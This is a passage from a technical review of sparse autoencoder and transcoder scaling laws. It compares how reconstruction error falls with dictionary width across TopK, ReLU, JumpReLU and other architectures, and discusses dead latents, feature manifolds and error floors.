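TopK can have a steeper curve without having a larger exponent. The table below compares the TopK law at k = 128 with three hypothetical weaker architectures. One has a larger A, another has a higher floor, and the third has a lower exponent, with A chosen so that its errors match the higher-floor case at both ends of the range.

| Dictionary | Error at 4,096 latents | Error at 23,170 latents | Error at 131,072 latents | Apparent exponent |
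|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK law, b = 0.221, e = 0.177 | 0.518 | 0.410 | 0.336 | 0.125 |
| A larger by 30% | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.383 | 0.139 |
| Floor higher by 0.08 | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.416 | 0.105 |
| Exponent lowered to 0.164 | 0.598 | 0.494 | 0.416 | 0.105 |

Gao and colleagues found a steeper curve for TopK than for ReLU. This counts against the idea that the two share a floor and differ only in offset, because ReLU would then have the steeper curve.

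The plot cannot show whether ReLU has a lower exponent or a higher floor, because in the example the two cases differ by about 1% in the middle of the range and agree at both ends. The distinction matters because a lower exponent would only make ReLU's width multiplier grow, while a higher floor would prevent ReLU from matching TopK's lowest errors at any width.

### Training length, learning rate and drifting L0

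A third possibility is that the widest ReLU dictionaries were undertrained. Wide dictionaries need more training than narrow ones, so training them all for as long as the narrow ones need can flatten the curve of error against width.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries with an average of 32 active latents on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using four widths and three training budgets. They report explained variance, which is one minus the normalised error. The table converts their best result for each combination of width and budget to normalised error.

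| Training tokens | Error at 16k latents | Error at 32k | Error at 64k | Error at 128k | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.361 | 0.339 | 0.335 | 0.327 | 0.047 |
| 640 million | 0.348 | 0.320 | 0.301 | 0.289 | 0.089 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.347 | 0.319 | 0.297 | 0.280 | 0.103 |

Every row uses the same architecture, model and sparsity, yet the apparent exponent more than doubles with the longer training budgets. The narrowest dictionary barely improves after 640 million tokens, while the widest is still improving at 1.28 billion. An architecture that learns more slowly would therefore appear to scale worse in any sweep with a budget this short.

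Too little training is unlikely to explain Gao and colleagues' ReLU result. On GPT-2 small, they trained the ReLU baselines for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, or about 51 billion tokens in total, and the Gated and ProLU baselines for six passes. They used similar settings on GPT-4. In a separate sweep, their TopK dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents converged after 0.6 to 7.9 billion tokens, depending on width and learning rate. ReLU would have to converge many times more slowly than TopK for 51 billion tokens to be too few.

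Repeating the same data eight times probably did no harm either. Koriagin and colleagues varied the number of distinct activations separately from the total amount of training. Their 128k-latent dictionary needed only about 160 million distinct activations before replaying them became nearly as good as using new ones.

Learning rate is a more plausible problem, at least for Gated and ProLU. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which a TopK dictionary converges falls as 1/√n, or by a factor of 5.7 over a 32-fold range of widths. The learning rates they tried for Gated and ProLU span only a factor of four, which is enough for a 16-fold range. If the best rates for these baselines also fall as 1/√n, some of the narrowest or widest dictionaries were trained at a poor rate. This is less likely to affect ReLU, for which they tried rates spanning a factor of eight.

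In ReLU dictionaries, L0 can also be slow to settle during training. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a case where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. The wider dictionary, trained for half as long, therefore used over 40% more active latents to reach about the same error.

In a comparison at fixed L0, a handicap like this would appear as higher error at the largest widths. The increase depends on how strongly error responds to L0. If error responded as in the TopK law for GPT-4, a handicap of this size affecting only the widest dictionary in a 32-fold range of widths would lower the apparent exponent by about 0.02. On the steeper ReLU frontier from Pythia, it would lower the exponent by nearly 0.04. Interpolating to a common L0 doesn't remove the problem, because it uses the frontier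 the dictionaries have reached so far, not the one they would reach with more training.

However, Anthropic's default training run at the time used about 0.4 to 0.8 billion tokens, far fewer than Gao and colleagues' baseline runs. An unsettled L0 is therefore a serious concern for short sweeps, but less so for theirs.

The same Anthropic update includes a scaling study of ReLU dictionaries, but the missing ReLU exponent cannot be calculated from it. The researchers trained dictionaries on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. They wanted to find the best way to divide a compute budget between the number of latents and the number of training steps, so they varied both and kept the learning rate and other settings fixed. They tracked the training loss, which was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty.

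A wider dictionary can lower this loss by reconstructing better or by using smaller activations, and its L0 can also change. In a separate set of dictionaries with 131,072 latents on the same kind of model, raising the penalty coefficient from 2 to 10 reduced L0 from 82 to 9 and increased the normalised error from 0.10 to 0.25. Because the loss combines error and sparsity, and both can change with width, its slope against width is not the exponent b at a fixed L0. Replacing the L1 penalty with L0 in the combined measure gave similar trends, but that version has the same limitation.

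On the available evidence, differences in training are a weak explanation for the ReLU result. They could still matter, because nobody outside the project can see which learning rate was selected at each width or how close the baselines' errors were to convergence. Small errors can also produce a modest difference in the exponent, since over a 32-fold range of widths, an error that is 7% too high at the widest point lowers the apparent exponent by 0.02.

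### Other sweeps with several architectures

The SAEBench dictionaries allow a second, rougher comparison between ReLU and TopK. On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 127, TopK's error is about 23% lower than ReLU's at 4,096 latents and 26% lower at 65,536, so ReLU's apparent exponent is about 0.015 lower. The figure at 4,096 latents is interpolated between neighbouring L0 values.

On Pythia-160M, ReLU's apparent exponent is about 0.08 at an L0 of 59, and TopK's is 0.11 at an L0 of 80. The mismatch in L0 probably accounts for only a small part of this difference. On both models, then, the difference has the same direction as in Gao and colleagues' results. But 500 million tokens is little training data for 65,536 latents, and a ReLU dictionary whose L0 had not settled could produce gaps of this size.

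Dead latents probably cause JumpReLU's widening gap to TopK on Pythia, and they also make JumpReLU's exponent look worse. The next table gives apparent exponents between the smallest and largest SAEBench dictionaries, with TopK at an L0 of about 80 and JumpReLU's errors adjusted to the same L0. The last column repeats the calculation using only live latents.

| Model | Architecture | Apparent exponent, all latents | Apparent exponent, live latents only |
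|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.109 | 0.119 |
| Pythia-160M | JumpReLU | 0.063 | 0.118 |
| Gemma 2 2B | TopK | 0.136 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 0.122 | 0.143 |

When we count every latent, JumpReLU's error falls more slowly with width than TopK's in both models, and on Pythia its apparent exponent is little more than half of TopK's. The two architectures are indistinguishable if we count only live latents. Each estimate uses just two widths and rounded percentages, so the match is partly luck that it is this close, but it still suggests that JumpReLU and TopK share an exponent.

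*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers a similar set of architectures (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK) at 16,384 and 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The full training budget is again 500 million tokens. Two widths are enough to calculate an apparent exponent but not to separate b from the floor. Because the widths differ only fourfold, the apparent exponent is also sensitive to noise, and a 2% error in either measurement changes it by about 0.014.

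*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) compares TopK and Switch SAEs across widths. A Switch SAE saves compute by dividing the dictionary into several smaller TopK autoencoders, called experts, and routing each activation to just one of them. Mudide and colleagues trained both kinds with k = 32 on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, for about 820 million tokens. They also trained ReLU and Gated dictionaries, but only with 24,576 latents, so those results don't show how error scales with width for either design.

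At the same width, Switch dictionaries had a higher error than TopK, and the gap narrowed as width grew. The narrowing alone does not show that Switch has a better exponent. If two architectures share an exponent and a floor, their total errors converge as both approach the floor, even though the width multiplier between them stays constant. Mudide and colleagues also describe the number of extra latents that Switch needs as shrinking, which a shared floor would not explain. But they fitted no width exponents, so it is hard to judge how large that effect is.

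Their explanation for the higher error fits an offset well. Because only one expert processes each activation, different experts have to learn some of the same latents. Roughly 5 to 10% of the decoder vectors in Switch dictionaries had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in TopK. If 10% of latents were redundant at every width, a Switch dictionary would behave like a TopK dictionary with 90% as many latents. It would then need about 1.1 times as many latents to match TopK at any width, and the exponent would not change. Looser forms of redundancy could make this multiplier larger.

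### Exponents fitted to one architecture at a time

Several recent fits do include a floor, but each covers a single architecture. From their 96 BatchTopK runs, Koriagin and colleagues obtained a law that, rewritten in terms of error, is

error = 0.240 + 0.328·n^(−0.486) + 0.440·N^(−0.477)

The coefficients match their measurements when n is in thousands of latents and N is in millions of activations. N is the effective amount of training data, which discounts repeats. If U is the number of distinct activations and R is the number of times each is repeated after its first use, then

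N = U·(1 + R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*)))

R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and it falls as the dictionary gets wider, from about 24 repeats at 16k latents to about 8 at 128k. The separate data term improves on a plain width law because it keeps the width exponent from absorbing all of the effect of undertraining. Koriagin and colleagues also trained TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, but only at a width of 32k. TopK and BatchTopK had almost the same error at that width (0.319 and 0.320). JumpReLU's error was 0.237, but it used about 100 active latents per token instead of 32.

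In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 JumpReLU dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public Google DeepMind collection, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At 62 of those layers the collection has only two widths, so they fitted a power law without a floor. At the other six it has up to seven widths, reaching about a million latents, and they fitted Gao and colleagues' full law.

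| Source | Architecture and model | L0 | Exponent b, with a floor | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | TopK, GPT-4 | 32 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Koriagin and colleagues | BatchTopK, Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Zaher and colleagues | JumpReLU, three layers of Gemma 2 2B | 50 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.12–0.23 |

The apparent exponents in the first two rows, for widths from about 16,000 to 131,000 latents, are nearly equal, but the fitted exponents differ by a factor of three. TopK and BatchTopK are too similar for architecture to plausibly explain that gap. The two models might differ, but the fits are also poorly constrained, because over a short range of widths a larger exponent with a higher floor produces almost the same curve as a smaller exponent with a lower floor.

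At the largest budget, Koriagin and colleagues measured errors of 0.347, 0.319, 0.297 and 0.280 at four widths. These four points cannot distinguish an exponent of 0.16 from one of 0.49. An exponent of 0.486 with a floor of 0.243 reproduces all four errors to within 0.0012, and an exponent of 0.163, the value from GPT-4, reproduces them to within 0.0017 if the floor is 0.113. Both fits miss by less than the full law's typical error across the 96 runs, which is 0.0048. Each point comes from a single run, so there is no estimate of the noise between runs.

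A wider range of widths would distinguish the two curves. At about a million latents, the first predicts an error of 0.257 and the second 0.231, a difference of about 10%, which could be measured with one well-trained dictionary. The same problem would affect any comparison of architectures over only a factor of eight in width, since each fit could give a different combination of exponent and floor.

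Gao and colleagues' floors are uncertain too. Their joint law has a floor between about 0.16 and 0.20 for every k from 32 to 512. They also fitted the error of TopK dictionaries on GPT-4 against training compute, choosing the best width for each budget, and obtained a floor of 0.09. Even with unlimited compute, no dictionary can have a lower error than a fully trained one of unlimited width at the same k. If the compute fit used a k between 32 and 512, at least one of the two floors only describes the fitted data and is not a real limit.

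The Gemma Scope collection covers a wider range of widths than Koriagin and colleagues' sweep, but its widest dictionaries are the furthest from convergence because their training budgets grew more slowly than their width. At the first two layers of the 9B model, the 128K dictionary has a higher error than the 16K one at an L0 of 50. Before fitting the six layers with several widths, Zaher and colleagues therefore removed points where error rose with width, or where the local exponent was implausible or increased with width. This excluded 19 of 212 points, mostly at the two largest widths.

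Removing points where error rises is reasonable, but removing those where the curve gets steeper is riskier. A law with a floor always flattens, so removing these points favours the law being fitted. The fitted floors and exponents may partly reflect this choice, as well as undertraining in the remaining points.

At the three Gemma 2 2B layers, including a floor in the fit raises the exponents from 0.12–0.23 to 0.38–0.40. All three layers use the same architecture, and Zaher and colleagues conclude that most of the variation between the exponents fitted without a floor comes from the layers' different floors. Comparing architectures on different layers could therefore show a difference in exponent that comes only from the layers.

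They also compare JumpReLU with TopK, but they use an exponent fitted without a floor for JumpReLU and one fitted with a floor for TopK. Five-sixths of the way through the Gemma models, their JumpReLU exponent is within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues' law gives for GPT-4 at the same depth and an L0 of 50. They take this as a sign of similar scaling and suggest that the missing floor, and perhaps TopK's advantage, explains why their value is a little lower. Treating Gao and colleagues' law the same way as the Gemma data, with a straight line between 16,384 and 131,072 latents, gives an apparent exponent of about 0.10 for TopK, against about 0.15 for JumpReLU. JumpReLU's steeper curve is not evidence that it scales better, because GPT-4 is much larger than either Gemma model and exponents fall with model size.

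## Theory: what sets the exponent

In the simplest model of a sparse dictionary, every architecture has the same exponent. The model treats an activation as a sum of features, which are the concepts a language model represents, and assumes that one latent captures one feature. A feature's importance is the average squared error from leaving it out, which depends on how often it occurs and how large it is when it does.

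Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how a power law follows. Suppose that the importance of the i-th most important feature is proportional to i^(−(1+a)), with a above zero. A dictionary of n latents does best by capturing the n most important features, and its error is the total importance of the rest:

error ∝ sum over i > n of i^(−(1+a)) ≈ n^(−a)/a

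The exponent b therefore equals a, which is a property of the activations. The dictionary's activation function does not appear in the derivation. The assumed order of learning has some support. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found that dictionaries learn concepts roughly in order of their frequency in the data.

Architectures can still differ by an offset in this model. If one architecture spends m latents on each feature, it captures only n/m features, and its error is m^a times higher at every width than if it spent one latent per feature. Its width multiplier is m, meaning that it needs m times as many latents to reach the same error.

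An architecture might instead capture each feature imperfectly, leaving a share r of its importance as error. If A·n^(−a) is the normalised error from missing features, the total becomes

error = r + (1 − r)·A·n^(−a)

Shrinkage in ReLU autoencoders raises the error floor but leaves the exponent unchanged. With a penalty of λ = 0.4 and features of size 1, r is 0.04.

The model is too simple in at least one respect. The exponent in the joint law that Gao and colleagues fitted rises with k, but a does not depend on k. The derivation puts no limit on the number of active latents, so it cannot describe tokens that contain more than k features.

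In this model, an architecture changes the exponent only if the number of features it captures does not grow in proportion to its width n. If that number grows as n^c, the error falls as n^(−a·c).

### Dead latents

A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the error depends on the number of live latents. If the same share of latents is dead at every width, the reducible error rises by a constant factor and the exponent doesn't change. For example, Gao and colleagues' law gives an exponent of a = 0.22 at k = 128, so a dictionary with half its latents dead has 16% more reducible error than one of the same width with none dead. If the dead share grows with width, the exponent falls.

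Templeton and colleagues trained three ReLU autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a latent as dead if it was inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Width | Dead share | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Over both steps, the number of live latents grows roughly as n^0.7, so an exponent of 0.22 in live latents would appear as 0.15 in n. This slow growth may partly reflect short training, because Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for the widest dictionary to make the best use of a fixed compute budget. In the SAEBench JumpReLU dictionaries on Pythia-160M, live latents grow only as about n^0.53, which accounts for their low apparent exponent.

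Dead latents tend to stay dead because a latent that never activates has no effect on the reconstruction and so receives no gradient. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents in TopK dictionaries with about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. They reduced this mostly by combining two methods:

- **Tied initialisation.** Each encoder vector starts out parallel to the same latent's decoder vector, so a latent initially writes the direction it detects. The two can then diverge during training. This presumably helps because a latent's early activations are more likely to reduce the error, and it also substantially improved the final error.
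- **An auxiliary loss, AuxK.** Training flags latents that have been inactive for about 10 million tokens. For each token, it takes the flagged latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to predict the error e = x − x̂ that the live latents leave. If their prediction is ê, the extra loss is ‖e − ê‖², usually with a weight of 1/32. Dead latents then receive a gradient toward whatever the dictionary is missing, at about 10% more compute.

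With both methods, only 7% of latents were dead in the 16-million-latent dictionary on GPT-4. Even if a dictionary with 131,072 latents had no dead latents, the number of live latents would grow as n^0.985, which barely changes the exponent. The ReLU baselines also had few dead latents, so TopK's steeper slope must have another cause.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) show in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that the activation function can affect how the share of dead latents changes with width. They split a latent's pre-activation into a constant part from the average activation and a part that varies between tokens. If the average is large compared with the variation, many latents are dead before training starts. Those pointing away from the average always have negative pre-activations. In a TopK dictionary, many others have positive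 pre-activations but never rank among the k largest.

Let γ be the length of the average activation divided by the typical size of the variation around it. For randomly initialised latents, Simon and colleagues derive

share dead under ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

share dead under TopK ≈ Φ(t − C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 when they test for activity on 100,000 tokens. The number t is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability k/n. Width does not appear in the ReLU formula, but t rises with width at a fixed k. For example, with γ = 4 and k = 64, about 14% of latents start out dead under ReLU at any width. Under TopK, the share is 91% at 8,192 latents and 98.7% at 131,072. Live TopK latents therefore increase from about 720 to 1,680 while the width increases 16-fold, which corresponds to c = 0.3.

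In practice, training revives many of these latents. If it revived none, they would give TopK a worse exponent than ReLU. AuxK helps latents that fail to rank in the top k, but those with permanently negative pre-activations recover only as the dictionary's bias approaches the average activation. When γ is high, this recovery is so slow that 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million training steps in synthetic experiments.

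The problem mostly affects models other than language models. With identical training settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries without dead latents on every language model they tried. Subtracting the average activation before training removes this cause of dead latents. Gao and colleagues similarly initialise the bias at the geometric median of a sample of activations.

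Latents can also die when the activations occupy few dimensions, because many randomly initialized latents then point in directions where the activations vary little. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, estimate that attention outputs effectively use about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Among public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, those trained on activations with a lower effective dimension had more dead latents.

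Their remedy is to start all latents inside the subspace where the activations vary most. Combined with an optimiser designed for sparse gradients, this cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of 1 million latents on attention outputs. The initialisation also reduced dead latents in transcoders. The share of dead latents therefore depends on what a dictionary reconstructs as well as on its activation function, so two targets could appear to have different exponents because of initialisation alone.

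Even with an auxiliary loss, dead latents can reappear when L0 is low. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports this for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 15 on synthetic data, and more severely for the Matryoshka variant. Many of these latents did fire, but too rarely to count as live. Whether a latent for a rare feature counts as dead therefore depends on how many tokens the researchers check. This matters most in wide dictionaries, whose latents fire less often on average.

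### Feature manifolds

The simplest model also assumes that one latent is enough for each feature. Some features may instead be manifolds, whose values form a curve or surface in several dimensions. A cyclical concept, for example, might form a circle. A dictionary can represent a circle with a few latents as axes, or cover it with many latents that each handle a short arc. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle, the training loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen.

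If common manifolds can absorb many latents in this way, a wider dictionary may use its extra latents to represent them more finely instead of capturing rarer features. To analyse this trade-off, Michaud and colleagues adapt a theory of ordinary neural networks from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), in which a network divides its capacity among many separate data manifolds of different sizes. In their version, a dictionary divides its latents among features. Each latent serves one feature, and different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so the total loss is the sum of the losses for each feature.

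Let pᵢ be the frequency of feature i, again proportional to i^(−(1+a)), and let nᵢ be the number of latents assigned to it. If the loss on each feature falls as nᵢ^(−β), the best dictionary minimises

sum over i of pᵢ·nᵢ^(−β), subject to the nᵢ adding up to n

At the optimum, one more latent must bring the same benefit wherever it goes, because otherwise moving a latent would lower the loss. That benefit is proportional to pᵢ·nᵢ^(−β−1). Setting it equal across features gives

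nᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+a)/(1+β))

The outcome depends on which of a and β is larger.

| | β greater than a | β less than a |
|---|---|---|
| Where most latents go | Spread over many features | A few common features |
| Number of features captured | Proportional to n | Proportional to n^((1+β)/(1+a)) |
| Loss | Falls as n^(−a) | Falls as n^(−β) |

When β is greater than a, refining a common feature soon stops being worthwhile, and the result matches the simplest model. When β is less than a, latents pile up on common manifolds. With a = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the ten most common features take about 70% of the latents in a very wide dictionary, and a tenfold increase in width captures only five times as many features. Even a single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold, and a dictionary with 100 million latents captured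 just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not resolve whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows a or β for a language model. To estimate a, they measured how often latents fire in two public Gemma 2 dictionaries. Between about the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, the frequency fell with rank as i^(−0.74) in one and i^(−0.57) in the other. They take this to suggest that a is between 0.5 and 0.7. But in their notation the frequency falls as i^(−(1+a)), so these slopes imply negative values of a, which their model does not allow. The slopes are also a poor guide to a because latents need not match features one to one. They also use the exponents of language models' own scaling laws, which range from 0.07 to 0.34, as another speculative guide.

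To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on single artificial manifolds. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, which is below all their estimates of a, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Every point on these surfaces was the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, which corresponds to a feature that can be weak or strong, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Further latents then don't reduce the loss on the manifold and can represent rarer features instead. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic and call this probably the strongest argument that manifolds are harmless to scaling.

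They also looked for piled-up latents directly. Latents that cover the same small manifold should have nearly parallel decoder vectors, but only about 10 to 100 latents in some Gemma dictionaries had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined closely, each such neighbour was dead. Near-parallel latents were more common in a ReLU dictionary for an image model, but these could just be duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage. On balance, the evidence from language models is against large-scale piling up.

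An architecture could change the exponent through β, since β depends on how efficiently latents cover a manifold. In Brill's theory, the corresponding exponent is inversely proportional to the manifold's dimension, D. It is at least 2/D for piecewise constant approximations and at least 4/D for piecewise linear ones. ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries all produce piecewise linear reconstructions, so this argument gives no reason to expect different exponents. Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK, but their toy experiments with ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries are consistent with this. Both kinds kept improving on hollow spheres and levelled off when the distance varied.

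Zaher and colleagues provide more evidence that the exponent comes from the data. They trained TopK dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 latents, with k = 32, on 150 synthetic manifolds, varying dimension and curvature independently. Among manifolds of at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. The experiment shows that geometry can change the exponent, but it doesn't test whether the activation function can too, because every dictionary used the same architecture.

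### What the floor consists of

Hollow manifolds could produce an apparent floor, since a loss proportional to n^(−0.05) falls by only 10% over an eightfold range of widths. Gao and colleagues' noise explanation is similar. They expect the less structured parts of an activation to have lower exponents, with pure noise as the extreme case. When they trained TopK dictionaries with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors of 768 dimensions, the exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. With an exponent of 0.04, halving the error would take about 34 million times the width.

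In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested which part of the error persists as width grows. They fitted a linear map from the original activation to a dictionary's error vector, and they call the part it predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In a middle layer of each of two Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear error of JumpReLU dictionaries stayed roughly constant with width at a fixed L0, while the linear error fell. In four other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat, but there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

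To interpret this, Engels and colleagues divide the error into three sources:

- features that the dictionary has not learned
- a dense part of the activation that no sparse dictionary can represent, such as noise
- error that the dictionary introduces when it reconstructs the features it has learned

A linear map should be able to recover much of the first two but little of the third. On this reading, the dictionary introduces most of the nonlinear error, while noise would contribute mainly to the linear error. Part of the linear error also seems to persist, because the fitted curve for total error levels off above the nonlinear error. Gao and colleagues' account would then explain only part of the floor.

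Engels and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the right answer. They took a dictionary's own reconstructions as inputs, hid some of its latents, and added known amounts of noise before or after reconstruction. The estimates of dense and introduced error correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, even without noise, so the three-way division remains tentative.

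Other tests suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error. New dictionaries trained on each part left 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error unexplained, a modest difference. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the nonlinear error is probably not just noise that has no effect on them.

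Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and replaced the JumpReLU encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that chooses the active latents over several steps. With the same number of active latents, total error fell by 3 to 5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed. The encoder is therefore probably not the main source of nonlinear error. A different activation function might still reduce this error by leading training to different decoder vectors. Engels and colleagues studied JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries but not ReLU ones, so their results don't show whether ReLU has a higher floor.

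Curvature is another possible source of error. For any one token, a dictionary with k active latents reconstructs within a flat subspace of at most k dimensions, while a curved manifold bends away from any flat approximation. In Zaher and colleagues' synthetic experiment, curvature was the best predictor of the error at the largest width, explaining 51% of the variation by itself, compared with 23% for dimension. The dictionaries reconstructed exactly flat manifolds with almost no error. This is consistent with nonlinear error persisting, because the gap between a curved surface and its flat approximation is not a linear function of position. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the remaining error would persist at unlimited width.

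Curvature also predicts most of the variation between Gemma layers in exponents fitted without a floor. Zaher and colleagues attribute this largely to curvature's effect on the floor.

### Activation functions as proximal operators

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK from a single optimisation problem. For a fixed dictionary, the aim is to find non-negative activations z that minimise

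½‖x − (Dz + μ)‖² + λR(z)

where R is a sparsity penalty. A standard way to solve this is the proximal gradient method, which alternates between a step that reduces the reconstruction error and a step that applies the penalty. The penalty step replaces a vector u with the v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v). This operation is the proximal operator of the penalty.

Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, one round of the method gives the proximal operator applied to Dᵀ(x − μ). Replacing Dᵀ and the constant term with learned weights and biases turns this into the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. The penalty determines the activation function:

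| Penalty on non-negative activations | Proximal operator | Activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations (L1) | Subtract λ, then set negative values to zero | ReLU with a shifted bias |
| Number of active latents (L0) | Keep values of at least √(2λ) unchanged, set the rest to zero | JumpReLU |
| No more than k active latents | Keep the k largest values unchanged, set the rest to zero | TopK |

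Keeping a value u adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds u²/2, so keeping it gives a lower loss only when u exceeds √(2λ), which is the JumpReLU threshold. Zhu and colleagues use these results to explain why JumpReLU and TopK outperform ReLU. Both correspond to direct limits on the number of active latents, while the L1 penalty used with ReLU only approximates such a limit.

The result does not predict a difference in exponent, because it describes how to choose activations for one token with a given dictionary and does not involve width. It also treats all three encoders as a single step of the same method, so they share the error from stopping after one step.

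It does suggest two other kinds of difference. All three functions produce only non-negative activations, so a concept with two opposite poles needs two latents. Zhu and colleagues' AbsTopK keeps the k values with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative, so one latent can represent both poles. In the simplest model, if every feature had two poles, this would halve the number of latents needed at any width. With a = 0.22, the reducible error would be 14% lower, which is an offset.

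The L1 penalty, by contrast, could raise the floor. If the active decoder vectors are perpendicular, the penalty shrinks each activation by λ, which adds λ² of squared error per active latent. At a fixed L0 and λ, this extra error is the same at every width. ReLU's curve would then be flatter than TopK's even though their exponents are the same, which matches the direction of Gao and colleagues' measurements. However, keeping L0 fixed might require a different λ at each width, and the extra error would then vary too.

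Gao and colleagues' refinement test re-optimises the activations after training. Repeating it at several widths could help settle whether shrinkage causes ReLU's flatter curve. If it does, refinement should bring ReLU's slope close to TopK's.

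## Transcoders and sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer

Switching from an SAE to a transcoder changes the dictionary's task, while changing its activation function does not. Whether transcoders are more faithful per latent therefore depends on which SAE they are compared with and how much of the model the dictionaries replace.

| Comparison | Same target? | What a smaller loss increase means |
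|---|---|---|
| One transcoder against an SAE on the same MLP's output | Yes | A better reconstruction, at least of the parts of the output that the model uses |
| One transcoder against an SAE on the residual stream | No | Possibly just that the transcoder replaces a smaller part of the model |
| A transcoder at every layer against an SAE at every layer | Only if the SAEs reconstruct MLP outputs | Less accumulated error, although the SAEs leave the original MLPs running |

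At equal width and L0, a transcoder without a skip connection has the same number of parameters and active latents as an SAE trained on the same MLP's output. Their normalised errors can also be compared directly, so comparing the two is the cleanest test of the claim.

### One MLP output, without a skip connection

Dunefsky and colleagues trained ReLU transcoders and ReLU SAEs on one MLP in each of three models: layer 8 of GPT-2 small, layer 15 of Pythia-410M and layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B. The width was always 32 times the model's dimension, which gives 24,576, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. They varied the L1 penalty, which gave L0 values of up to about 140, 250 and 70 respectively. When they substituted the reconstructions into the model, the transcoders traded off sparsity against fidelity at least as well as the SAEs in all three models, even though an SAE should have the advantage because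 its input already contains the activations it has to reconstruct.

They also noticed that the gap seemed to widen on larger models. This is weak evidence about scaling with width, because the model, the MLP and the dictionary all grow together. The plot for Pythia-1.4B also contains only six dictionaries.

The training setup may have favoured the transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for the SAEs, and they acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders. They also trained on only 60 million tokens, at most a tenth of what Gao and colleagues' TopK dictionaries needed to converge, so the result may partly reflect which kind of dictionary learns faster. Loss is also an insensitive measure for a single MLP. In all three models, replacing the MLP's output with its average raises the loss by only about 0.1, so every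 dictionary has to fall within that range.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes Google DeepMind's public dictionaries for Gemma 2, reports the opposite ranking. At a fixed L0, JumpReLU transcoders on Gemma 2 2B increased the loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites these two results as an example of conflicting published comparisons and suggests that researchers may have tuned the training recipe for their own method.

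Paulo and colleagues provide a third comparison, using TopK dictionaries trained on 8 billion tokens. The next table gives their figures for Pythia-160M, with variance explained converted to normalised error and loss increases shown as percentages of the original model's loss. The dictionaries probably have 32,768 latents and k = 32, since the average loss increases are close to those listed elsewhere in the paper for that configuration.

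| Layer | SAE error | Transcoder error | Skip transcoder error | SAE loss increase | Transcoder loss increase | Skip transcoder loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.147 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.241 | 0.257 | 0.126 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
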